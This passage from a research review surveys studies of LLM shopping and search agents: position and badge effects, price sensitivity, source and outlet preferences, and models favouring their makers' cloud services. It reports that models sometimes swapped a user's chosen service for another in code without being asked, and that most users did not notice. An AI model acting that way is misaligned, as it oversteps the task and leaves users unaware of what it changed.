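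Rewriting a product's title raised its share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most rewrites had little effect, and only a quarter of the combinations of category and buyer showed a statistically significant gain. The largest gains were above 20 points. A leather desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 from a new title that began with its size and material and placed "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" earlier. The same title raised its share by 5.3 points with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini.

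GPT-4.1 had based that title on its own picks as a buyer, which may explain why the title worked best when GPT-4.1 was the buyer. The experiment changed one title at a time, so it doesn't show what would happen if all eight sellers rewrote theirs. Part of the average gain would presumably disappear, since the shares on a page always add up to 100%.

### When one product is plainly best

When products differ in many ways, there is no single correct choice, so Allouah and colleagues built simpler pages with seven identical products and an eighth that was slightly cheaper or better rated. An agent picking at random would miss the best product 87.5% of the time.

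| Failure rate | One price 1% lower | One price 10% lower | One rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models mostly did better, although Claude Sonnet 4 overlooked the higher rating four times as often as its predecessor. Judging by their explanations, the models sometimes missed the difference and described all the products as identical. At other times they noticed a lower price but dismissed it as a display error, or preferred the "standard" price. Missing a 1% discount costs a shopper very little, but the dismissals are more worrying because a model that distrusts an unusually low price might also reject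 a large saving.

When the prompt included a requirement, such as a brand, a colour or a budget, the newest models almost always met it. Among them, only Claude Sonnet 4 failed, in 3.8% of the trials with a colour requirement.

These tests also show that the conditional logit weights, which are averages for shelves like those in the main experiment, can be badly wrong for other shelves. GPT-4.1's price weight from that experiment implies that a product 1% cheaper than seven otherwise identical rivals should get about 12.7% of the picks, barely more than an equal share, but GPT-4.1 chose it 91% of the time. A tiny discount largely determines the choice when nothing else differs but has little effect when the products also differ in brand, rating and reviews.

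The formula also implies that the ratio between two products' chances of being picked does not depend on what else is on the page. If an agent picks one lamp twice as often as another, it should keep doing so after a third lamp is removed. In Blankenstein and colleagues' test of interchangeable tools, bias depended on which tools were listed, so this assumption needs checking for products too. It cannot be tested with ACES, which always shows the same eight products in a category.

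### Plain lists and instructions to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues tested whether the preference for the top row came from the way models process screenshots by giving them the same data as a numbered text list without pictures, as a shop might supply it directly to an agent. The position effects remained. For Claude, the odds of being chosen were 7.5 times as high in first place as in last, and for GPT-4.1 they were 2.9 times as high. For Gemini, third place had the highest odds, twice those of last place, though its estimates are less precise because they come from only 100 lists per category.

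The badges had much larger effects in the list than on the page, so figures from one interface don't carry over to another. From the same 10% starting point, an Overall Pick badge raised a product's selection rate to 58% with Claude, 56% with GPT-4.1 and 73% with Gemini. The Sponsored tag lowered it to 1.8% with GPT-4.1, compared with 8.0% on the page. The effects may be larger because the list gives each badge its own labelled field, which is harder to overlook than a small mark in a screenshot.

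Telling the models not to be influenced by position reduced its effect only a little. With Claude, being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 3.5 under the ordinary prompt and by 2.8 under the prompt with this instruction. That drop is more than three times its standard error if the two runs are independent, though the researchers describe it as no significant change. The factor fell from 2.9 to 2.7 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.9 to 1.5 for Gemini.

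Telling the models that the user was price-sensitive had a larger effect. A 10% price cut now raised a product's odds by 81% with Claude and 165% with GPT-4.1, and the Overall Pick badge no longer affected either model's choices. The top-row factor fell to about 1.8 for both. In the text list, GPT-4.1 no longer favoured the first place. A stated preference gives the model another basis for choosing, much as a request for a copy of an email overrode list order in Li and colleagues' tool tests.

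### Putting a price on a preference

Weights on different features are hard to compare, but dividing by the price weight converts them into money. In ACES, a feature that adds Δ to utility lets a seller multiply the price by

λ = exp(−Δ / β_price)

without losing share. For Claude, a place in the top row is worth a price increase of 113%, and for GPT-4.1 it is worth 91%, but for Gemini only 17%. An extra 0.1 in the rating is worth 35%, 67% and 28% respectively. The largest of these figures go beyond what the experiment tested, since only about 1% of the listings had more than double their original price.

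Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such values more directly. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications and added one sentence of marketing to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it no more than half the time. The price premium at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent. Each product appeared first in half the trials and had the marketing sentence in half.

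At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with an added sentence, whether the sentence was a neutral fact or a claim that over 10,000 customers had bought the product. But it stopped preferring the product with the neutral sentence when it cost 2% more, and the one with the sales claim when it cost 12.9% more. Choice rates at equal prices can also misrank how strongly different wordings affect choices. The product marked "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of equal-price trials, but the warning offset a price premium of just 1.6%. A product described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" instead of "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" won only 72% of trials, but the wording offset a premium of 22.3%.

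In Buecheler and colleagues' headphone tests, no sentence offset a price increase of more than about 22% for GPT-4o, whereas the ACES weights imply that an Overall Pick badge offsets a 65% increase for GPT-4.1. The tests used different models and messages, but the products shown also differed. Buecheler and colleagues paired otherwise identical products, and GPT-4o almost never chose one that cost 10% more than its match. The ACES weights predict that GPT-4.1 would do so 46% of the time. A cue seems to offset a much smaller price increase when the difference in price is easy to see.

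A high price-equivalent can also mean that a model ignores prices. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing products with the strong sales claims at more than double the price, but it also picked the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the price gap was 10%. A preference for one position can similarly be mistaken for indifference. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product in about 97% of trials, which puts the marked product's share near one half.

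The figures are rough even for GPT-4o. The value of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% to over 26% across six pairs of headphones, and rewording the task moved the values of strong claims by up to about eight points. Buecheler and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of the sentences more than the exact percentages. They also don't call the result willingness to pay, because the prompt doesn't specify the user's budget or preferences.

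### What an agent would pay for a hotel room

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, did estimate willingness to pay, using a method that economists developed for people. They asked three models to choose between two hotel rooms in each of 240 pairs. The rooms varied in view, floor, club access, minibar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The researchers fitted a logit model to each model's answers and divided the weight of each feature by the weight of price, with the sign reversed:

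WTPₖ = −βₖ / β_price

This model uses price in dollars instead of its logarithm, so the result is a dollar amount. The table compares some of the values with those from a 2015 study of people by Masiero and colleagues, which is also the source of the room features.

| Value in HK$ per night | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
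| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued the view less than people did, and valued the club and free cancellation more. Reusens and colleagues use the human values only as a scale. Those values came from guests at one kind of hotel in Hong Kong a decade ago, so they don't establish what every traveller should value.

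The values changed greatly when the researchers altered the prompt. Swapping the order of the two rooms raised GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365 and lowered Llama's from HK$511 to HK$193. Rewording the prompt affected Gemini's values least and turned some of Llama's negative. Each estimate is based on only 240 answers, so some of this variation may be noise.

The length of a description mattered too. When the prompt omitted that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails, the value of access fell by almost half for all three models. Adding two sentences about boats and sunsets nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the others. Hotels could exploit this, as tool suppliers can. Part of the effect is rational, though, because a club with free breakfast is worth more than one the guest knows nothing about.

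Information about the user changed the values most. After three examples in which the user had chosen the more expensive room, the estimated value of the club rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. When the prompt described a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so no trade-off could be estimated. For a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's estimated value for the club was HK$92,562 a night.

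That last figure can't be taken literally. No two rooms in the test differed by more than HK$1,600, so any larger value only means that price rarely outweighed the feature. The same applies to Llama's values for the club and free cancellation in the table. With both the business description and three expensive examples, Gemini's choices appeared to favor higher prices, so its willingness to pay could not be meaningfully interpreted. Several smaller models also failed in the basic test, some because they nearly always chose the first room.

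### Beyond a single screen

Randomisation makes the ACES estimates causal, but only for the features the researchers varied and the page they built. The experiment did not vary delivery times or return policies, which might matter more than a badge. In their slides on the study, Allouah and colleagues point out that the agent reads no customer reviews, never scrolls or goes back to compare products, and has no information about the shopper's past purchases. It names a product without having to click through and buy it.

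The number of product pages an agent opens could change how much position matters. An agent that opens only the first few never sees the rest, while one that opens them all has more facts to choose by. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 sessions using five models with field data on people. The agents inspected more listings than people did. They were still less likely to open lower-ranked listings, but the disadvantage was smaller than for people, and they were least likely to open listings in the middle.

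Wadi and Ma found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models did little reasoning before answering. The ACES researchers excluded reasoning models as too slow for shopping and switched off the optional reasoning in Claude and Gemini, so the position effects they measured may be larger than those for an agent that reasons at length.

Position effects also depend on the task. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and models chose from 48 songs in random order. Most of the models showed weaker position bias than the people did. Choosing a song is a different task from buying a washing machine, and the models differ from those in ACES, so the result doesn't contradict the shop experiment. But it is a reason not to assume that agents are generally more sensitive to rank than people are.

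Allouah and colleagues revised their paper in December 2025. A poster with the same main title, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, shows results for three newer models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. As before, position effects differed between models, the Sponsored tag reduced a product's chances of being chosen, and the shop's endorsement raised them. The poster gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show whether position matters less in newer models.

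## Choices among sources in web search

All eight products in the ACES shop came from one site. An agent that searches the open web also has to choose among websites, and it may have a source preference, meaning that it tends to select items from one website or publisher over equally suitable items from another.

A count of the sites an agent picks can't show whether a site's name affects the agent's choice. If an agent picks Amazon listings far more often than Etsy listings, the search engine may have returned more Amazon pages or placed them higher, or the Amazon listings may have suited the request better. The agent's picks can also vary between runs. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) removed these explanations and then tested for an effect of the name.

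In the study, 12 models received 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for places to stay and 2,536 for research papers. The requests came from existing benchmarks, although 572 of those for places to stay repeat others with the city changed. Each model wrote its own query, and the search service Tavily returned up to ten results, each with a title, a text snippet and a web address. The model could select any number of results or search again. It could not open pages, so it had to judge each result by its title, snippet and address.

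### Comparing like with like

To control for the quality of the items, Song and colleagues divided each request into requirements that a reader can check, such as "machine washable" or a price limit. Another language model judged whether each result met each requirement. It was given only the title and snippet, with the site's name and address removed, so bias for or against the site was less likely to affect its judgments. People also labelled 850 of the results. The model's labels matched theirs on 85–89% of requirements, about as often as people's labels matched one another.

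The researchers then paired results from different sites that appeared in the same list and met exactly the same requirements. Because they compared only results that the search had returned, a site got no credit for appearing often. To control for position, they rotated every list, as Blankenstein and colleagues had done with tools, and compared the two results at the same position. For example, they checked whether the model selected the Amazon listing when it was third in the list, and did the same for the Walmart listing. If the model selected only one of the two, that site won; if it selected both or neither, they tied.

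A site's average result would still depend on its opponents. A shop that the search engine mostly returns alongside unpopular sites would win often without being a favourite. Song and colleagues therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, a method for rating competitors who have not all played the same opponents. Each site *i* gets a rating βᵢ, and the probabilities of a win for *i*, a win for *j* and a tie are proportional to

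exp(βᵢ), exp(βⱼ) and ν exp((βᵢ + βⱼ)/2)

where ν determines how common ties are. The model estimates all the ratings together, so a win over a strong site counts for more than a win over a weak one. The researchers set the average rating to zero and define a site's preference score as its chance of winning against an average site minus its chance of losing:

τ = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν exp(β/2))

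Suppose a site has a rating of 0.4 and ν is 2. Since exp(0.4) is about 1.49 and exp(0.2) is about 1.22, the score is 0.49 / (1.49 + 1 + 2.44), or about 0.10. The site wins about 30% of its comparisons with an average site, loses about 20% and ties the rest, so the agent selects its items 10 percentage points more often than the average site's. Without ties, the same rating would give a score of about 0.20.

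Giving each site a single rating is a simplification. The correlation between the model's predictions and the actual results for each pair of sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.76. Some of the mismatch is due to chance, but a site may also do better against certain competitors than its rating implies.

### Which sites the models preferred

The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the 12 models, in percentage points, for the four most frequent sites in each kind of search.

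| Shopping | Places to stay | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: −6 to +27 | Tripadvisor: −14 to +5 | arXiv: +16 to +34 |
| Walmart: +11 to +25 | Facebook: −52 to −19 | ScienceDirect: −1 to +18 |
| eBay: −18 to +23 | Expedia: −21 to −3 | OpenReview: +1 to +29 |
| Target: 0 to +12 | Booking.com: +6 to +21 | Medium: −26 to −5 |

Of these 144 combinations of model and site, 110 showed a statistically clear preference for or against the site. The median score was +15 points for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. Only Amazon and eBay were preferred by some models and avoided by others, and GPT-5.4 nano was the only model to avoid either. Preferences differed even between similar businesses. All 12 models preferred Walmart but only two preferred Target, and ten preferred Booking.com while half avoided Expedia.

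These 12 sites supplied about a quarter of all results, so their scores are based on a lot of data. Among all the sites with enough pairs to rate, only about 15% of the ratings differed clearly from zero. The other sites may still have advantages or disadvantages too small to detect in this data.

Some of the avoidance is probably sensible. Of the twenty sites that appeared most often for shopping, models generally avoided YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram, none of which is mainly a shop. A video review of a blue cotton shirt could meet every requirement on the judge's list, but a shopper can't buy the shirt from the video. The type of page may account for many of the largest negative scores, but it can't explain the gap between Walmart and Target.

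### When the worse item wins

Song and colleagues next paired items that met the same requirements except for one, which only the better item met. They counted the comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and kinds of search). It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

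Coming from an avoided site hurt a good item more than coming from a preferred site helped a poor one. In shopping, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the worse item 78% of the time when the better item came from an avoided site and the worse one from a neutral site. It chose the worse item 30% of the time when that item came from a preferred site and the better one from a neutral site.

The 68% figure overstates how often users ended up with an inferior product. The judge was told not to assume anything missing from the title and snippet, so the "worse" item may only have had a less complete snippet. A shirt can be machine washable even if the snippet doesn't mention it. If the better item was on YouTube, choosing the shop's listing may also have been the right decision. But the same judging rule applied in the reverse case, so incomplete snippets alone would not produce a gap of 68% against 2%. Repeating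 the comparison with only shops would show how much of the gap comes from the type of page.

### Hiding and swapping the site's name

Items that meet the same requirements can still differ in other ways, such as how much detail the snippet gives. To isolate the effect of the name, Song and colleagues showed 11 of the models the same lists with the web addresses removed and every mention of the site replaced by "the website". They then restored the addresses, and finally the names in the text.

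Restoring all this information raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 percentage points and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of the models, the web address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change. The experiment may underestimate the effect of knowing the site, because a masked snippet can still reveal where it came from. One masked example, an eBay listing, still has an item number and the condition "New with tags".

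The second experiment kept each item's text fixed and swapped the addresses. The researchers paired items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site, and asked the model to choose exactly one. Each item appeared under both addresses and in both positions, so neither its text nor its place in the list could favour one site.

In all three kinds of search, all 12 models chose an item more often when it carried the preferred site's address than when it carried the avoided site's. For products, the difference ranged from 19 percentage points for GPT-5.4 nano to 65 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose an item 82% of the time under the preferred address and 18% under the avoided one. The differences were 9 to 21 points for papers and 3 to 24 for places to stay. Three of the 12 differences for places to stay were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

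These differences show that the address affects the choice, but its effect is probably smaller in an ordinary search. The model had to choose between two items that met the stated requirements equally well, so it had little else to base its choice on. The same was true of the tiny discounts among identical products in ACES.

### Learned associations

Song and colleagues tested whether training can teach a model to use a site's name as a shortcut. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products using direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. In each pair, one product met one more requirement than the other. The researchers labelled the products with the names of invented sites, such as Kelto and Varnis, and controlled how often each name went with the better product.

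Before training, the models chose each site about half the time when the products met the same requirements. After training, they chose a site 70–75% of the time if its name had appeared on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, and 25–29% of the time if it had appeared on the better product in 20% of them. When each site's name had appeared on the better product equally often, the choices stayed near 50%. The models had therefore learned to rely on the name, even though the training rewarded them only for choosing the product that met more requirements.

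The same method reduced an existing preference for Amazon. The three models initially chose Amazon in 54–63% of equal pairs against eBay, Etsy or AliExpress. After training in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose it in 50–52%. Only someone who can train the model can use this remedy, and the researchers tested it only on small models and shopping.

This explanation differs from the one that Blankenstein and colleagues tested, in which repeated mentions of a service made a model choose it more often. Here the model learned to associate a name with better items. Commercial models may have learned something similar, since sites with higher preference scores also tended to have items that met more requirements. For the 20 most frequent sites, the correlation was 0.78 in shopping, 0.60 for places to stay and 0.68 for papers. These correlations don't show what was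 in the models' training data, so the origin of the models' preferences remains uncertain.

### Filling in a missing price

A model can also prefer a source because of a guess about something the snippet omits. In one example, a shopper wanted a shirt for under $50, and neither listing gave a price. The model chose Walmart over eBay "due to typical Walmart pricing".

Song and colleagues tested five models on pairs of products, one from a preferred shop and one from an avoided shop. They then added the same suitable price to both listings, or added an instruction about the shops to the system prompt. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop's product.

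| Model | No change | Same price added | Told the address is unrelated to price | Told the other shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

The missing price explained most of Tulu's preference but little of Qwen's. Telling the models that the address had nothing to do with the price changed almost nothing. Telling them that the avoided shop was usually cheap worked better, but the operator has to know in advance which shop the model avoids, and the statement may be false. Supplying the actual price is safer when the operator can get it.

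### The same content under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to separate the effect of a source's name from the effect of its content. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of news stories or paper abstracts that had the same meaning but different wording, attributed the two versions to different sources, and asked which was better. For products, the two listings differed only in the shopping platform. A model that judged only the content would choose each source about equally often.

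Most of the models had clear preferences, especially the larger ones. Song and colleagues also found that newer Qwen and Llama models had stronger preferences than older ones from the same families, so more capable models aren't necessarily more neutral.

Asking a model which sources it considers best is a poor way to predict which ones it will choose. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 nano to rank shopping platforms, the share of comparisons each platform won had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. When the model chose between products sold on those platforms, the standard deviation was below 4 points. A company that only asked the model about its brand would greatly overestimate how much the brand affects sales.

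Preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose the version of a paper attributed to the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the paper was about medicine, but 19% of the time when it was about computer vision. They chose Best Buy in 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. A single score for each site, as Song and colleagues use, averages over these differences.

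#### News outlets

In their first case study, Khan and colleagues used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of American news outlets. For each event, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the outlets' names. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices tended to follow the names rather than the articles.

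Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) had measured a similar effect on citations in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*. They gave models a question and two articles about the same event, one from each side, and calculated

CPI = (*L* − *R*) / (*L* + *R*)

where *L* and *R* are the numbers of citations to the left- and right-leaning articles. Five models scored between 5.0 and 10.6%. The highest figure means that about 55% of the citations went to the left-leaning article and 45% to the right-leaning one, a real but modest imbalance. Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced it, and swapping them shifted it by about the same amount again. Conventional search programs given the same articles showed little imbalance and responded much less to the names, so most of the effect probably came from the language model rather than the retrieval step.

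#### Sellers on Amazon

The second case study concerned sellers who compete to supply the same product on Amazon. Most of their names are unfamiliar, so the test shows how models weigh price, ratings and delivery when they know little about a seller's reputation. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B put more weight on price, while Mistral Nemo put more on ratings and feedback. All the models gave more weight to price and ratings than Amazon's program for choosing the default seller does, because that program heavily favours products that Amazon sells or ships. An agent could therefore help a shopper get around a platform's default.

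### Can a prompt remove the preference?

In the news study, Khan and colleagues told the models to put aside their preconceptions about outlets and judge only the articles. This had little effect, and sometimes it increased the share going to left-leaning and centrist outlets. Dai and colleagues tried two instructions to avoid bias, one of which had the model first analyse each article's leaning. Both increased the imbalance in nearly every case.

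Prompts worked well, however, for choices among Amazon sellers. Telling GPT-4.1 nano to focus on price raised how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%, and telling it to focus on delivery raised how often it chose the one with the fastest delivery from 53.9% to 69.3%.

Khan and colleagues see no conflict between these results, because the news prompt asked models to suppress a preference and the seller prompts asked them to adopt one. The difference may also come from the criteria. The news prompt told models to look for a well-rounded view and supporting evidence, and an outlet's reputation can influence that judgment, whereas a model can read a price straight from the listing. In ACES, too, saying that the user was price-sensitive weakened position effects more than telling models to ignore position did. A user who cares about something specific is therefore better off stating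 it, though this won't necessarily even out the choices between sources that meet the criterion equally well.

A more elaborate prompt might do better. In *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, Park and Kim (2025) used a program to find prompt wording that considerably reduced the effect of outlet names on models' judgments of an article's political slant. It is unclear whether such prompts would also change which articles an agent selects.

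### When trusting a source is reasonable

A site's name may suggest things that a snippet doesn't show, such as whether a shop accepts returns or whether reviewers have checked a paper. Dai and colleagues therefore reject hiding outlet names as a solution, because a model that cannot tell an established newspaper from an unknown site may cite more false information. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences they found are desirable.

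If a model uses a shop's reputation as evidence about missing details, its preference for that shop should shrink as the listings become more complete. Suppose 90% of one shop's shirts cost less than $50, compared with 60% of another's. An agent with a $50 limit should choose the first shop if neither snippet gives a price, but it loses that reason once both show a price of $40. When Song and colleagues added the price, Tulu's preference shrank, while Qwen3.5 27B still chose the preferred shop 94% of the time. Qwen may have used the shop's name as evidence about other unknowns, such as delivery or fake goods, or it may have favoured the name itself.

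In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts, each attributed to an invented source. The facts concerned invented people, places and products, so the models could not rely on memory. Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. The researchers consider trust in institutions generally reasonable but argue that no ranking suits every context. For example, interest groups can capture an institution, and members of a marginalised group may know more about their own situation than officials do.

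Their next experiment is harder to reconcile with a reasoned use of reputation. When the same social media user's version appeared twice, all 13 models switched to it from the government's version, although the copy added no evidence. When two different users supported that version but the text appeared only once, the models kept the government's version. Search results often contain copies of the same text, so this preference for repeated text could affect an agent's answers. Training one small model to ignore repetition and prompting it to consider credibility together reduced the effect by 78–79% in the two main tests.

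Models also have trouble recognising a source under a different name. GPT-4.1 nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when Khan and colleagues gave its name, but in only 53% when they gave its account name on the social network X. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could benefit from a trusted outlet's reputation by imitating its name, because models rely on how similar names look.

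Even well-founded trust can harm suppliers. Suppose one of two booking sites has the better offer 55% of the time, and the search snippets don't show which offer is better. An agent acting for a single traveller should always choose that site. If every agent did so, the other site would get no bookings, even though it had the better offer for 45% of travellers. An agent that opened both pages and compared the offers could often find the better one without relying on reputation, but the agents in the study by Song and colleagues could not open pages.

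## Preference for the maker's own products and the effect of the harness

Google makes the Gemini models and also sells speech recognition, storage and databases. When a Gemini model writes a program that uses one of these services, it may be favouring its maker or choosing what any model would choose. A high share for Google is consistent with both. In *The Invisible Hand*, the study that began with the rewritten Dragonfly program, Zhang and colleagues found that seven models used Google's services in over 78% of their speech-recognition programs. DeepSeek-V2.5, which Google did not make, used them in 98.6%. A Gemini model could therefore choose Google in 90% of its programs for this task without favouring its maker.

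Vertical integration bias is how much more often a model picks its own maker's ecosystem than unaffiliated models pick it on the same task. Unaffiliated models are those whose makers sell none of the competing services. They have probably learned from much of the same public code and documentation, so they provide a baseline for how often a model picks a service without a commercial tie to its seller. If a model picks its maker's services 50% of the time and unaffiliated models pick them 30% of the time, the bias is +20 percentage points.

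### Provider preferences without a control group

Zhang and colleagues wrote 17,014 prompts for 30 kinds of task that need an outside service. Some prompts asked for new code. The others supplied code that already used a particular service and asked the model to debug it, translate it into Java, extend it, test it or remove unused lines. The seven models returned about 591,000 usable answers.

For new code, the researchers measured concentration with the Gini index. With the counts for *n* providers sorted from smallest to largest, it is

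GI = Σᵢ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *x*ᵢ / (*n* Σᵢ *x*ᵢ)

The index is 0 when all providers get equal use and (*n* − 1)/*n* when one provider gets all of it. Shares of 5, 5, 10, 20 and 60% give 0.50. The median in the study was 0.80, so the models concentrated heavily on a few providers. Market share explained only part of that concentration. In cloud hosting, Amazon appeared in over 30% of programs, close to its 32% share of the market, but Microsoft's Azure, with 23% of the market, appeared in 2%.

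A high Gini index doesn't show which vendor a model favours. Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google on eight of the 15 tasks that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could all serve, while most of the other models leaned toward Amazon. Meta's Llama 3.1 also preferred Google to Amazon, so Gemini's preference may not be due to Google having made it.

When the prompt already contained a service, the models sometimes replaced it without being asked. This happened in 11,582 of 571,057 answers (2.0%), with the highest rate (3.9%) in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google's services were the most common replacements, and Microsoft's were replaced most often. Most cases came from debugging and translation. Adding a test or a feature led to a replacement only 0.3% of the time. Some replacements in translated code may have been necessary, because a Python library may have no Java version. In the researchers' user test, 87%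 of participants did not notice the change directly.

Telling the model to keep the named service lowered the rate by an average of 19.9 points on a smaller set of prompts, many of which had triggered replacements. Asking for a fair and objective answer, which doesn't specify that the user wants to keep the existing service, raised Claude's rate from 33.4% to 41.7%.

### Adding unaffiliated models

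VIBench, the benchmark in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, added the missing control group. Its 20 scenarios include storing documents, sending messages between programs and managing encryption keys. Catal and colleagues divided every scenario into four subtasks and wrote each subtask as a plain instruction, a program with gaps to fill, and an instruction followed by a list of documented providers. Thirteen models answered each prompt five times, producing 15,600 direct generations (single answers without tools).

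Ten models had ties to an ecosystem in the test: Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba, or Microsoft and OpenAI, which the researchers treated as one. DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast served as the unaffiliated controls. The bias of model *m* is

VIB(*m*) = Σₛ *w*ₛ (*p*ₘₛ − *c*ₛ)

where *p*ₘₛ is the share of the model's choices in scenario *s* that go to its maker's ecosystem, *c*ₛ is the controls' share for the same ecosystem, and *w*ₛ is the fraction of the model's outputs that come from that scenario. The table also shows the overall shares, which may differ from the bias by a rounding error of 0.1.

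| Model | Own ecosystem, direct | Controls, direct | Direct bias | Bias as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0% | 28.2% | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.8% | 28.2% | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 27.2% | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 35.1% | 27.2% | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 37.9% | 25.7% | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Amazon Nova-2 Lite | 11.8% | 25.7% | −13.8 | not tested |
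| IBM Granite 4.0 H Small | 3.2% | 0.2% | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| IBM Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 2.8% | 0.2% | +2.6 | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash (Alibaba) | 3.3% | 0.3% | +3.1 | not tested |

In direct generation, six of the ten affiliated models picked their makers' services more often than the controls did, by a statistically significant margin. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova-2 Lite, picked their makers' services significantly less often. Granite 4.0 H Small's rate of choosing IBM was only 2.9 percentage points higher than the controls' rate, but about 16 times as large.

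The measured bias depends on which models serve as controls. Gemini 2.5 Flash's direct bias would be +13.3 points against Mistral alone and +28.1 against Grok alone. Any single model would be a poor baseline, since Amazon's Nova-2 Lite picked Google 44.7% of the time, almost as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. An average over several models is steadier. The eight models from Google's competitors picked Google 28.5% of the time on average, close to the controls' 28.2%.

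The measured bias also depends on what counts as the maker's ecosystem. GPT-5.4 picked OpenAI's own services 3.6 points more often than the controls and Microsoft's Azure services 3.2 points less often. Its direct bias appears close to zero because these two differences nearly cancel when combined.

Catal and colleagues also calculated a version of the Gini index for each model. Its correlation with the direct bias was −0.015, so a model's overall concentration is almost useless for predicting whether it favours its maker.

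### From single answers to agents

In the agentic test, ten models each built small projects in OpenCode, an open-source harness that works with models from many companies. Each project had ten files: four matched the direct subtasks, two contained helper code, and four did other jobs, such as translating or summarising text. Across the 2,000 runs, all seven affiliated models showed a positive bias, the largest being +39.2 points.

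The increase over direct generation was significant for six of the seven, but the averages combine very different changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias rose from +30.9 to +39.3 with a plain instruction and from −3.5 to +39.1 with a list of providers. Nova Pro's bias rose from +4.9 to +51.0 with a plain instruction but fell from +16.8 to +10.6 with a list.

The order of that list affected choices as much as the bias did. In a separate agentic test, four affiliated models chose their maker's ecosystem 67.3% of the time when it was listed first and 30.2% when it was listed last. Tests therefore need to rotate the order of providers as well as the order of tools.

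Agents might favour their makers more because they know from the start that they need ten files and plan to use one provider throughout. To test this, the researchers asked three models to write the same ten files in a single answer, without tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for 43.2% of the four core files in a single answer, compared with 79.0% as an agent. Nova Pro chose Amazon for 23.3%, compared with 70.0%. The difference was much smaller for GPT-5.4 Mini, at 37.9% compared with 43.5%.

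Knowing about all ten files therefore doesn't explain most of the effect in Gemini and Nova. But the single-answer test removed OpenCode's prompt, the tools and the step-by-step work together, so it doesn't show which of them matters.

### How an early choice spreads

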